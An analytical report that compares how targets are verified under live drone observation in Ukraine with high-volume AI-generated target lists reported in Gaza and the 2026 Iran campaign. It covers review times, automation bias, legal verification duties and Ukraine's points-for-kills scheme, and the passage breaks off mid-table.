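# Live visual confirmation and high-volume machine target lists: how targets are checked in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

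## How a target is found, checked and struck

Targeting means choosing a person, vehicle or place to attack, checking what it is, and attacking it. In Ukraine's war, somebody usually watches the target live before the strike. This may be the crew of an attack drone or a spotter, who is a person on the ground or a reconnaissance drone crew that finds a target and guides others to it. Reports on Israeli operations in Gaza and on the American campaign against Iran in 2026 instead describe decision-support systems that propose targets far faster than people can examine them. These systems are software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. The two approaches differ in how much human time each target gets, who does the checking, and where a person may come to rely too heavily on a machine.

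*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report, describes the first way from inside an underground command post on the eastern front. On a screen of live drone video, a red frame appeared around a Russian soldier sprinting along a tree line. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates into Delta, the Ukrainian military's shared battlefield map, and within minutes three attack drones were closing in. The first missed, and the officer sent the location and a video of the miss to drone teams from two other units so they could try.

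The second way starts with a list of people whom software has marked as suspected militants. Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such software in the Gaza war. One recalled spending about "20 seconds" on each marked person before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. The Israeli army, in a reply that The Conversation quotes, says instead that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of the targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also call the early reports of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect". The Israeli scene is therefore less well supported than the Ukrainian one, which reporters embedded in command posts described, because it depends on an unnamed officer's recollection that the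 army's account contradicts.

### The steps from detection to damage assessment

Both scenes follow the same sequence. Detection is noticing that something is there. Nomination is proposing it as a target, which a human or a machine can do. Verification is checking that the target is what somebody claims it is and that the law permits attacking it. Approval is an authorised person's decision to allow the strike. Damage assessment is the attempt, after the strike, to find out what the weapon hit and whether the target needs another attack.

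| Step | Target under live observation | Target on a machine-made list |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A drone crew or spotter sees it, sometimes after software marks it on the video | Software picks it out of collected data, such as satellite images |
| Nomination | A person classifies it and enters it on a shared map | Software recommends it |
| Verification | The crew, and officers watching the same video | An analyst, working from the record |
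| Approval | Often a local commander with delegated authority | An authorised officer, one target at a time or under a general permission |
| Strike | A pilot steering by live video, or a gun crew firing at coordinates | An aircraft or launcher that receives the coordinates |
| Damage assessment | The same crew or a neighbouring one, often at once | Intelligence staff, from imagery or reports gathered afterwards |

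James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the military mission that assists Ukraine, describes live confirmation in an article for the Modern War Institute. Software flags a probable vehicle in one crew's video. A person reviews it and classifies the object only as specifically as the picture allows, for example as a "howitzer", or just as a "car" or "unknown". The entry then appears on the shared map with its coordinates, time, imagery and the name or handle of whoever reported it. The commander responsible for that area can attack with any weapon within reach, and a crew about to strike can ask the people who found the target whether it is still moving. Andreasen wants the US Army to buy Delta, and he describes the system working well.

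He contrasts it with the usual American chain, in which a sensor's report goes up to an intelligence section for validation, a headquarters ranks it, another cell assigns a weapon, and the order goes back down. In his view, every handoff takes time and loses context. That is fair, but a handoff also lets someone who did not find the target question it. When the people who find, check and strike a target all watch the same video in the same few minutes, they have the same context but may also make the same mistakes.

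Software can shorten the American chain as well. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite images, suggested a decommissioned tank as a target and prompted soldiers to confirm it. Once they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The soldiers' confirmation nearly combined verification and approval, which are formally separate steps.

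Real units mix the types in the table's columns, and can combine a target list with live observation. Associated Press' *Ukrainian midrange drones reshape the battlefield by targeting Russian supply lines* (2026) describes Ukrainian pilots who have target lists and satellite maps on their monitors, fly a drone for up to four hours, and steer it into a vehicle using its live thermal picture. Verification depends on whether anyone looks at the target again after it is added to the list, and on what that person can see.

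### Three measures of time

Press accounts of these wars are full of minutes and seconds, and the figures often measure different things.

*Detection-to-strike time* runs from the first sighting of a target to the hit. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. Méheut and Konovalova define the kill chain the same way, but their figures cover only part of it. They cite a battalion chief of staff, who said the time between a unit reporting an enemy position and artillery firing its first rounds had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. This excludes any watching before the report and the flight of the shells. NV, a Ukrainian outlet, summarized the article under the headline *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*, although the figure was for artillery.

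*Review time* is the human working time spent examining one nominated target before approval. The 20 seconds in Abraham's report are a review time, but many official figures that sound similar are not. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can turn processes of hours or days "into seconds", while humans always make the final decision (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). Such a process may consist largely of collecting data and passing it between offices, so his claim could be true whether or not the examination of each target became shorter. Output rates are not review times either. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets per hour* cites a goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Converting that into a review time would require knowing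 how many people share the work and what counts as a decision.

*Observation time* is how long someone has the target in live view before the strike. It limits what a watcher can learn by looking, but does not guarantee that the watcher learns it or acts on it. Bellini (2026), in *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds to look his target in the eye*, reports on a Russian pilot who had a young civilian on the live video of an FPV drone (a small attack drone steered through its own camera) and struck anyway. Russian military channels celebrated the footage as showing the killing of enemy forces.

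A hypothetical example shows how detection-to-strike time, observation time and review time differ. At 14:00 a reconnaissance crew sees a man with a rifle leave a trench. The crew keeps him in view continuously until an attack drone hits him at 14:03. Detection-to-strike time and observation time are both three minutes. Review time may be nearly as long if the crew and the duty officer spend those minutes trying to establish who he is, or much shorter if they decide at first glance and spend the rest guiding the drone.

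Suppose software links a house to a militant in March. An analyst looks at the entry for 15 seconds, an officer approves it, and it goes into a target bank, a stored list of approved targets with their coordinates. In September an aircraft bombs the house. The detection-to-strike time is six months, the review time is 15 seconds, and the observation time is zero.

The length of a kill chain is not evidence of how carefully a target was checked. Ranking strikes by length would wrongly suggest that the house was checked far more carefully than the man in the trench. A shorter chain doesn't mean a more careful check either. A gun crew may fire within three minutes at coordinates that nobody is watching any longer, while analysts may work for weeks on a building before it enters a target bank.

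### Automation bias and two other errors

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong guidance from the machine, as when an analyst approves an attack on a shopkeeper because the software listed him as a fighter. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an analyst might overlook a clinic next to the target because the software displayed no warning, even though the clinic was plainly visible in the satellite image.

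Algorithm aversion, which means rejecting correct advice because it comes from a machine, can also kill. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. They also point out that a person without automation bias may simply rely on the advice as much as its accuracy warrants, so automation bias and algorithm aversion are not opposite ends of one scale.

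Confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, can occur without a machine. A drone crew that expects soldiers in a village may mistake a farmer's spade for a rifle, and looking longer can make them more confident that they are right. Confirmation bias may also have affected the Vincennes crew, who believed they were under attack and may have read the signals as evidence of one.

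In a real strike, the errors are hard to tell apart. Suppose an officer approves an attack on a civilian whom software had nominated. Automation bias would explain the approval, but so would a prior belief that everyone in the district is a fighter, or a rule that told the officer to check only the person's sex. Attributing the error to automation bias requires knowing what the officer would have decided on the same evidence without the software's recommendation. The difficulty remains with live observation, because software also generates the coloured frames on the Ukrainian screens, and the watcher sees them before forming a judgement.

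### The duty to verify

The legal standard for checking a target is in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), known as Additional Protocol I. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires the people who plan or decide upon an attack, whatever software they use, to "do everything feasible to verify" that the objectives are "neither civilians nor civilian objects". They must also verify that the objectives are military and have no special protection, and that no other rule of the Protocol prohibits the attack.

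Two further articles cover cases of doubt. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as places of worship, houses and schools. If there is doubt whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Neither article specifies how much doubt is needed for its rule to apply.

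Article 52(2) defines a military objective by "the circumstances ruling at the time", so a house that was a lawful target when it entered a target bank may no longer be one on the day of the strike. Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one. A crew watching the target on live video may notice this in the last seconds, but an attacker with nobody watching is unlikely to notice it.

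The Protocol sets no minimum review time. "Feasible" can be interpreted in different ways, and some states have recorded how they read it. Algeria's declaration, reproduced in the World Intellectual Property Organization's treaty records, refers to what is feasible given the circumstances and "the information and means available at the time". Whether a check of a few seconds can meet the standard depends on what else the attacker could have done and what a person can establish in that time.

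Ukraine and Russia are parties to the Protocol. Israel has not joined it, and the United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. Customary international law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation, binds all four. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, it includes the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets. The presumptions in cases of doubt are less firmly established as custom, and American military lawyers long disputed them.

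### Kinds of evidence

No army publishes a log of how long its people looked at each target, so this comparison relies on indirect evidence. Reporters in Ukrainian command posts see targets found and struck, but only in units that agreed to receive them. Insiders can describe routine work that no visitor would witness, but they are few and mostly anonymous, and outsiders can seldom check what they recall. Official statements tend to describe the prescribed procedure, which a tired shift may not follow. Casualty records count the dead but don't show how anyone had checked the target. Investigations of single strikes come closest to the actual chain of decisions, but they usually begin with a strike that somebody already suspects went wrong, so they can't show how often checking fails. Only experiments can isolate automation bias, and they use volunteers and invented targets. Calculations of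 how much a check can establish depend on the accuracy of the error rates and working times used. Legal analysis can determine what the law required of an attacker, but not what the attacker did.

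## What field reports from Ukraine show about live observation

### One attack and the people who saw it

A drone was already filming the area and sending video to an underground command post of Ukraine's First Separate Assault Regiment when a Russian soldier ran along a tree line. According to Méheut and Konovalova, the software marked him with a red frame and used green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces, and orange where friend and foe were hard to tell apart.

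The duty officer nominated the man as a target by entering his coordinates, which put a diamond-shaped marker on the Delta map for every nearby unit to see. The officer was also one of the first people who could have stopped the attack, by not entering the coordinates. The crew of the drone filming the man had the closest view and could also have objected.

The article does not identify who approved the attack. Andreasen writes for the Modern War Institute that local commanders often hold that authority before any target appears. Higher headquarters can watch and redirect the effort, but local commanders do not have to wait for its approval. The approval here may therefore have been a standing permission that covered this soldier and anyone like him.

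The pilots of the three attack drones came next. An FPV pilot can steer away until the last moment, and so is the last person able to refuse. After the first drone missed, teams from two other units received video of the miss. They answer to their own commanders and could have declined. But they were asked to finish an attack that others had begun, and the video showed them a man whom a whole command post had already treated as an enemy. Méheut and Konovalova do not say whether he survived.

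A night attack near the city of Pokrovsk in 2024 followed a similar course. Michigan Public's *Inside a secret Ukrainian drone command post*, an NPR report, describes a duty officer with the call sign Pip who had to watch 16 to 18 live feeds. One pilot's bomb-carrying drone sent back infrared video of a soldier creeping towards the Ukrainian lines. The drone closed in and dropped a bomb, and the man lay still in the snow. An infrared camera shows a warm shape but little of the clothing, so his position and direction of movement probably identified him, and these are good evidence in front of a defended trench but much weaker evidence in a village.

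No observer stops an attack in either scene. Observers may well stop some, but a reporter who stays for a morning or a night could easily miss those cases. Several people in these accounts were in a position to refuse and nobody did, so the accounts don't show how much difference the chance to refuse makes.

Units that admit reporters may also be unusually good ones. *Drone units competition awards e-points for the most kills* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) reports that the drone battalion its columnist visited had one of the best records in hitting Russian targets. Such a unit probably has practised crews, and it has good reason to show them off. Because the reports use call signs and keep locations secret, they are hard for anyone else to check. Still, reporters working for different outlets in different years describe much the same arrangement, as does Andreasen, so the roles of the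 shared screens, the duty officer and the pilot are well established. Much less is known about how live observation works in units that have too few drones, exhausted crews or no working internet connection.

### Delta, Vezha and the second drone

Delta began as a digital map made by Aerorozvidka, a group of Ukrainian volunteers who flew reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed forces in the 2010s. The Defence Ministry took over Delta in 2023. According to *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, soldiers were entering more than 600,000 enemy objects a month by about 2024, and Delta kept all of them.

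The record behind each symbol on the map can help crews verify a target. An officer showed Méheut and Konovalova the entry for a Russian howitzer, which listed the time of the first sighting, the number of attacks on it and the units that had made them. Crews can open such an entry and judge the evidence for themselves, but a crew in a hurry can skip this step and fly straight to the symbol. The vehicle may have left, or the first classification may have been a guess. Andreasen warns that a stale coordinate or weak identification can send a technically successful drone to the wrong place.

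Vezha, Ukrainian for "tower", is the video system that feeds this map. A territorial defence battalion developed it, and the ministry connected it to Delta in 2024. It streams live drone footage to drone crews, gunners and command posts, and lets them talk to one another while they watch. Users choose their feeds by unit and place. The operator in Andreasen's account had thirty feeds on the screen, with more available.

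With that many feeds, more people can see a target than are looking at it. If Pip divided his attention evenly among 17 feeds, each would get about three and a half seconds of every minute, and with thirty feeds each would get two. In practice, people look where something is happening, and during an attack a whole room may watch one screen. But for most of a target's time on camera, the only person examining it closely may be somebody in the crew filming it.

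The reconnaissance drone matters most in the last part of an FPV attack. The attack drone flies low and fast with its camera pointing forward, and the picture often breaks up near the ground. The reconnaissance drone hovers higher with a steadier camera. Its crew keeps the target in the frame and tells the attack drone's pilot which track to follow or which side of a hedge to search, until the pilot can see the target too. The explosion destroys the attack drone's camera, so the reconnaissance crew looks at the result.

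The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post report, describes two pictures from an attack by the Spartan Brigade in April 2026. In the first, a Russian soldier notices the drone when it has almost reached him, throws his hands above his head and starts to run. The second shows his body from above. The newspaper interpreted the gesture as panic, which the running supports. But raised hands can also mean surrender, and when the drone is that close, its pilot has almost no time to tell the difference. A second camera filming from the start of the approach might have shown more of what the man was doing. The Post could not independently verify the brigade's videos.

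Delta's supporters also say it prevents mistakes. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian technology organisation Dignitas, told the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that tools like Delta have "dramatically reduced friendly fire". She gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because the map shows where Ukrainian units are. It is not evidence that Delta reduces mistaken strikes on civilians, because civilians do not report their positions to it.

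### Artillery observers, gunners' software and civilian tips

Artillery relied on spotters long before drones. An observer within sight of the target reports its position, watches where the first shells land and tells the gunners how to correct their aim. Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of Aerorozvidka, told Méheut and Konovalova that drone sightings once reached the guns through a chain of radio calls, and that the target was often gone before anyone could fire.

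Two Ukrainian programs shorten that chain. Kropyva is a digital map and fire-control tool that artillery units were the first to adopt widely. GIS Arta helps assign reported targets to guns within range. According to CSIS, Kropyva and Delta exchange data but are not fully integrated, so a correction in one may not immediately reach users of the other. Shipovich told CEPA that both also work offline. This lets a gun crew keep operating when the connection fails, but the crew may then be using outdated information.

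These programs pass on a position and help the guns hit it, but they do not confirm what is there. If an observer mistakes a tractor for a gun carriage, the software will help the guns hit the tractor faster and more accurately. Checking the target still depends on the observer and on whether a drone crew can see the same place.

Civilians can also be spotters. When Russian columns drove towards Kyiv in 2022, Honchar used Delta to combine other intelligence with tips from people who saw tanks pass their houses. The government also set up eVorog ("e-Enemy"), a chatbot through which people report Russian troops and equipment. Ukrinform's *Public intelligence* puts the number of users at 674,000.

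According to The Economist, the chatbot asks what the sender saw, where and when. It confirms the sender's identity through Diia, the Ukrainian government's app, and the location through the phone's satellite navigation. These checks make it harder for a Russian agent to plant false reports, but they establish only who sent the tip and where the phone was. To establish that the vehicle was a tank and is still there, somebody has to compare the tip with other sources. Without that comparison, The Economist warns, Ukraine might hit a place that the enemy had left, or one full of civilians.

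The Security Service of Ukraine runs its own chatbot. The agency's cyber security chief, Ilya Vitiuk, said in *SSU's chatbot helps destroy hundreds of enemy military vehicles* that the chatbot had received over 100,000 reports. His staff checked them with drone operators and other intelligence sources, compared them with satellite data and sent the results to artillery units. He credited this work with several hundred effective hits on large convoys. If "several hundred" means about 500, there was about one hit for every 200 reports. This ratio suggests that a tip seldom led straight to a strike, but it does not show how strict the checking was, because many people will have reported the same convoy.

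Hadi Al-Majdalani, a researcher in security studies, follows the same path from the sender's side in *Gamified War in Ukraine* (2026). Al-Majdalani points out that the person who sends a report by phone sees none of what happens afterward. Analysts may investigate the report or ignore it, or it may lead to artillery fire. The civilian therefore nominates a target but cannot correct the report if the tank drives off and a family returns to the house, a change that only a new observation can catch.

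### What the reported minutes measure

The most precise time in the field reports comes from an officer in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps, who said that artillery now responds to a reported target in three to five minutes, down from at least 20. This figure doesn't measure how long anyone observes or reviews a target, but any check made after the report has to fit into those minutes, along with aiming and loading the gun. Observers can take as long as they like over checks made before the report.

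The officer's figure doesn't show what the battalion cut. If the chain of radio calls Honchar describes took up most of the old 20 minutes, the faster process may have removed only waiting, but it may also have removed a chance for somebody along the way to question the report. Honchar's account makes the first explanation more likely, but Honchar helped create Delta.

*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), published by the French Institute of International Relations, credits satellite internet with "sub-5-minute sensor-to-shooter cycles" across drones, artillery and long-range systems. This can't be the full time from detection to strike for all of those weapons, since a drone needs hours to reach a refinery a thousand kilometres away. For long-range strikes, the cycle must end when the crew receives the target or launches.

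For FPV drones, the flight takes up much of the time. Méheut and Konovalova give no flight time for their three drones, but at an assumed 60 to 90 kilometres an hour, a drone would need about seven to ten minutes to fly ten kilometres. A drone launched closer to the target needs less time, and one already circling overhead may need only seconds. Méheut and Konovalova are presumably referring to circling drones when they write that anything moving in the "kill zone" along the front can be hit within seconds.

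The time from detection to strike includes the weapon's flight time, but this is observation time only if somebody keeps the target in view during the flight. When a reconnaissance crew does so, a slow weapon gives them several more minutes to notice that a man is unarmed or that a vehicle is an ambulance. They have less time when a gun crew fires three minutes after the report. Nobody in these accounts timed the review itself, meaning how long a person spent deciding what the target was.

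### Points for hits on video

Ukrainian units have another reason to film what they hit. Under the Army of Drones Bonus scheme, or ePoints, they earn points for killing or wounding Russian soldiers and for hitting equipment. They can spend the points on drones and other gear in an online shop run by the government agency Brave1. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to the Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, said about 95 percent of drone units use the shop, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front*.

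Analysts in a Kyiv office block told the BBC (*Kill Russian soldiers, win points*) that they go through thousands of hits a day, decide whether each target was "hit" or "destroyed", and award the points. The ministry then calls the strikes "verified". This verification is damage assessment, which establishes that a drone hit something and which unit gets the credit. It happens after the strike, too late to protect whoever was there.

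Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 819,737 video-confirmed strikes in 2025, nearly 240,000 of them on soldiers, according to its *“Army of Drones Bonus” program delivers results*. The count for 2026 had passed two million by 17 November, according to ministry figures reported in UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck* (2026). The ministry's separate count of soldiers killed or wounded by drones, reported in UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the Defense Forces have struck 302,000* (2026), helps show what the growth consists of.

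| Month of 2026 | Video-confirmed drone hits | Soldiers killed or wounded | Soldiers as a share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 105,800 | 29,572 | 28% |
| March | 157,200 | 33,989 | 22% |
| May | 181,128 | 30,548 | 17% |
| July | 226,370 | 30,272 | 13% |
| September | 255,930 | 32,739 | 13% |

Between January and September the monthly total of hits rose by about 150,000, but the number of soldiers hit rose by only about 3,000. Nearly all the growth came from other targets, many of them Russian drones. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces struck over 200,000 Russian military assets in June* (2026) gives 49,575 interceptions, a quarter of that month's hits. An interceptor that rams a drone in the air raises few questions about civilians. Fedorov had also announced that the scheme would start to reward more kinds of work, including air defence, so part of the rise may come from counting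 things that nobody counted before.

The exact numbers are hard to trust, partly because the ministry that publishes them also runs the scheme, promotes Ukrainian drone makers and wants to show that Russia is losing men faster than it can replace them. President Zelensky has called 50,000 Russian losses a month the "optimal level". The Post reported more than 35,200 soldiers killed or incapacitated by drones in April, while the later table has 33,961. Fedorov's statement that every June strike had been verified on video is also less impressive than it sounds, because a strike without a video would not have been counted.

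The total number of hits may also include the same vehicle more than once. A soldier named Dymytro complained to the BBC that units spent too much time claiming one another's hits, and that some units attacked vehicles that were already out of action in order to collect more points.

Even so, Ukrainian targeting is clearly high in volume. October's 257,264 hits come to about 8,300 a day, or one every ten seconds. If half of them were duplicates or invented, more than 4,000 a day would remain, not counting attacks that missed. A shortage of targets therefore doesn't explain the human attention in the Ukrainian system.

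The load on each watcher stays down because many people share the work. The Independent reported that at least 400 drone units were taking part in the scheme. Spread evenly over 400 units, October's total would be about 21 hits a day for each. Some units do more, such as the 427th regiment, which hit about 12,000 targets in nine months according to the website of the President of Ukraine. That is about 44 a day, which a unit of that size divides among many crews.

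None of these sources gives the number of crews, but it can be estimated from the number of missions. Ukrainian forces logged 1.8 million mission results in September, or 60,000 a day, in Mission Control, the part of Delta for planning drone flights, according to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have shot down* (2026). If each crew flew ten missions a day, that would take 6,000 crews, each scoring between one and two hits a day. At twenty missions a day, it would take 3,000. This estimate is rough because Mission Control covers reconnaissance and other flights as well as attacks, but it supports the idea of a high volume spread over thousands of crews, each with a handful of targets at a time.

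### Whether checking afterwards makes crews more careful

Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, two US Army lawyers, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that a crew might take more care before it strikes if it knows somebody will watch its video. A crew that expects points only for lawful hits also has a reason to identify the target correctly. The recording preserves what the crew could see when it attacked, so investigators can use it later.

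Bird and Lukomski also see two ways this could fail. They found no report that units must submit all their footage, so a unit could withhold footage of a doubtful attack. A unit might also strike on incomplete information because it wants the points. They think scarcity discourages such haste, since a crew with few drones can't risk wasting them.

That reply is less convincing now because the scheme gives successful units more drones, so the better a unit scores, the less it loses by using one up. The Independent quotes Fedorov himself calling the scheme "a self-reinforcing cycle". Withheld footage is a more serious problem. A crew that realises it has killed a farmer gains nothing by uploading the video and may incriminate itself. The errors that crews noticed are therefore the ones most likely to be missing from the collection in Kyiv, so analysts can't calculate an error rate from it,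 however carefully they work.

Errors that crews did not notice may also pass review. The analysts look at much the same pictures as the crew did, already labelled by the crew as showing a Russian soldier. Their task is to settle what was hit and who gets the points, and they have little time to do more. At two minutes per claim, checking an average day's claims in October would take about 35 people working eight-hour shifts. Bird and Lukomski note that the scheme does not appear designed to question operational decisions. A random sample of all attack footage, including flights nobody submitted for points, would be a much better test of how carefully crews choose targets.

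Points also influence which targets crews look for. The BBC reported that the value of an enemy soldier had risen from 2 points to 6, and by the time of the Post report it was 12. Brave1 raised it because Russia was sending small groups on foot and keeping its vehicles further back. But a person on foot is also the target that crews can most easily misidentify, because a civilian in a dark coat may look like a soldier from above. The system also encourages restraint by awarding ten times as many points for capturing a soldier as for killing one.

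Al-Majdalani raises a related objection, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a goal. Units may send several drones after something worth many points and put off work that earns fewer. Dymytro's complaint about vehicles that were already out of action fits this, but it is one soldier's account, and others who spoke to the BBC approved of the scheme.

The scheme's most useful effect on care may be accidental. A unit needs two videos to claim points, so it has a reason to keep a second camera on the target. If that camera is there before the strike, another crew is watching while the attack can still be called off. A camera that arrives afterwards to film the body offers no such protection, and the rule as reported does not say when the second video must begin.

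### Strikes without a live view of the people

Drones account for about 90 percent of strikes on enemy targets, according to *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026). If that share holds for July, when drones made about 226,000 hits, other weapons accounted for about 25,000 strikes that month. Many of those will have been artillery strikes.

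Gunners fire at coordinates and do not see the target. A drone crew often watches for them, and CSIS lists artillery correction among the missions that crews plan in Delta. But a gun crew can also fire at a position that someone reported earlier and nobody is watching now. Unlike an FPV drone, a shell cannot be diverted once fired, so a drone crew that sees a child walk into view can stop only the rounds not yet fired.

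A crew can also have a target in live view without seeing the people in it. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate military branch for drones, reported hitting 2,547 targets on one day in November 2026. UA.News' *Unmanned aerial vehicle forces set a record by taking out 806 invaders* lists 719 shelters and bunkers among them. Video leaves little doubt about the purpose of a dugout in a trench line, but it shows only the entrance to a cellar under a damaged house, so the crew has to infer who is inside from who went in earlier or from someone else's report.

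Such inferences become riskier in towns. In June 2026 the 7th Air Assault Corps (2026) announced that its drones had destroyed Russian drone sites at several locations. Its list included a facility near a café, a children's goods store, a library and a damaged private house. The wording leaves it unclear whether the store and the library were launch sites or stood near one. The corps said that it had found the targets through "successful analysis of the enemy's activity", which may have meant days of watching or a pattern of flights or radio signals that pointed to a building. The difference matters because Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I requires that a school or a house be presumed not to be in military use when there is doubt. The account also comes from the unit that carried out the strikes.

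Live observation becomes less regular further from the front. On 7 November 2026 Ukrainian forces attacked a base of Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, in occupied Berdyansk, 107 kilometres behind the line. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian forces strike elite Russian 'Rubicon' drone unit in occupied territory* (2026) describes footage of drones hitting several places around a building complex. The Associated Press found that some pilots at such distances steer by a live thermal picture. But the General Staff was still trying to establish Russian losses, which suggests that the video showed the buildings more clearly than the people inside.

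For other strikes, the evidence arrives much later. Ukraine hit a fuel depot near Prymorsk on 26 November 2026, and the General Staff confirmed the result only around 1 December, according to UNN's *The Defense Forces struck facilities from which the Russians directed drone attacks* (2026). The same notice covers a drone warehouse and three control points hit the night before, with the damage still unclear. This is an older and slower kind of damage assessment than in the FPV attacks, where the reconnaissance crew looks at the body within moments.

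Ukraine's longest strikes reach roughly 1,100 miles into Russia, according to an April 2026 Defence Ministry figure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported it in an article on the third attack that month on the Tuapse refinery. *Ukraine says drones hit 40 Russian oil, military targets* (The Times of Israel, 2026) cites a commander's count of 40 oil and defence-industry sites hit in 50 days. That is far fewer than 8,300 drone hits a day, but the weapons are usually larger and the sites employ civilians.

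A refinery does not move, so planners can study it for weeks. Kostiuk and colleagues write that commercial satellites passed over a given place hours apart in 2022 but were returning within minutes by 2025, so a recent image may be available shortly before launch. Planners can use that image to confirm that the storage tanks are still standing, but not to learn who will be on shift when the drone arrives several hours later. By then, there may be nobody watching who could turn the drone away. In this respect, a Ukrainian strike on a distant factory is more like an attack from a target bank than the pursuit of the soldier along the tree line.

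## Machine detection and self-guiding drones in Ukraine's war

Software also nominates targets in Ukraine. In the attack on the soldier by the tree line, it put a red frame around him, and the duty officer then accepted the target and entered his coordinates. Crews still usually watch what they strike, but software now influences where they look and how they identify objects, and it can steer the drone in the last seconds of flight.

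### What the detection software finds

The main detection program is Avengers, which the Defence Ministry's innovation centre built and connected to Vezha, the service that streams drone video to command posts. Its developers trained it on battlefield images in which people had marked and named the military objects. The program flags shapes in new video that look enough like those objects and gives each a probable label. Developers of such software can set how close the likeness must be. A lenient setting finds more real vehicles but also flags more things that are not vehicles.

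In September 2024 the ministry said Avengers was identifying up to 12,000 enemy targets a week, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine uses AI tools to identify Russian equipment* (2024). The ministry's release, *Kateryna Chernohorenko*, named after the deputy minister it quotes, gives the number as 12,000 pieces of equipment, without the "up to". Russia was not sending 12,000 new vehicles to the front every week, so the figure must include many vehicles counted more than once.

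In August 2026 the ministry announced in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time. UNITED24 Media's earlier *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* gave about 50,000 streams, so the volume seems to have doubled. DroneXL (2026) points out that nobody outside the system has audited these numbers.

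Even 100,000 streams is a small part of Ukrainian flying. Ukrainian forces logged 1.8 million missions in September 2026, so if each stream is one flight, Avengers examined about one in 18. This is only a rough estimate because the ministry doesn't define a stream. Most attacks probably go ahead without Avengers, though some drones have their own detection software.

The 70 percent figure measures the share of enemy targets that the software finds, not how many of its boxes are wrong. Suppose 1,000 Russian vehicles appear in a day's video and the software marks 700 of them. If it also marks seven puddles, about 1 percent of its boxes are false. If it marks 300 puddles, 30 percent are false. The ministry could truthfully report 70 percent in either case, but an operator should trust a box much less in the second.

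Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, gives a lower figure. "Automatic targeting allows us to capture less than half of the targets," he told Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. He attributed this to camouflage. But Digital State, a Ukrainian government website, claims that Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles even in fog, snow or low light.

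The two claims may be compatible. Software that can find a camouflaged tank might still miss most of them. In Andreasen's account for the Modern War Institute, the 70 percent applies to vehicles and equipment *visible* in the video, so a howitzer under a net and branches may not count as a miss. Matviyuk seems to mean all targets, including hidden ones, and he is describing his own experience with semi-autonomous drones, which may use weaker software than Avengers. He gave no data, but he builds such drones for a living and has little reason to understate what they can do.

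Neither figure includes a separate rate for people on foot. Andreasen writes that Avengers is used mainly to find vehicles and military equipment, while the ministry lists infantry among the objects in its training images. A rate for people would be more useful here than the overall rate, because a soldier and a civilian can look alike from above.

### What a frame leaves undecided

Méheut and Konovalova saw frames of different colours in the command post but mention none for civilians. Andreasen's examples of how a person may classify an object do not include civilians either. Unless the software has a category that neither account mentions, it can only show a farmer on foot as a doubtful case, as a soldier, or without a frame.

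The colours also don't seem to follow one code. The ministry illustrates its August announcement with a drone picture of a target in a green box, and CEPA describes a red marker that moves with a vehicle during an attack. An operator has to know what each colour means in the program they are using.

A frame marks part of the picture that resembles something in the training images. The operator still has to decide whether the object is really there, which side it belongs to, whether anyone is using it for military purposes and who is nearby. Even a correct red frame does not make an attack lawful, because the soldier inside it may be surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

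Andreasen distinguishes four layers of AI in Ukrainian units. The broadest is general-purpose software for translating, summarising and drafting. It has no direct part in a strike, though a summary that drops the word "probable" could make a weak sighting look certain. Two more layers detect objects, one on a single crew's display and the other across many feeds. The last, terminal guidance, keeps a drone on a target that a person has selected. The table divides terminal guidance by whether the radio link holds, and adds drones that choose their own targets, which Andreasen calls uncommon.

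| What the software does | Who sees the target | Whether a person can still stop the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Marks objects on one crew's live display | The crew | Yes, since nothing happens until somebody orders an attack |
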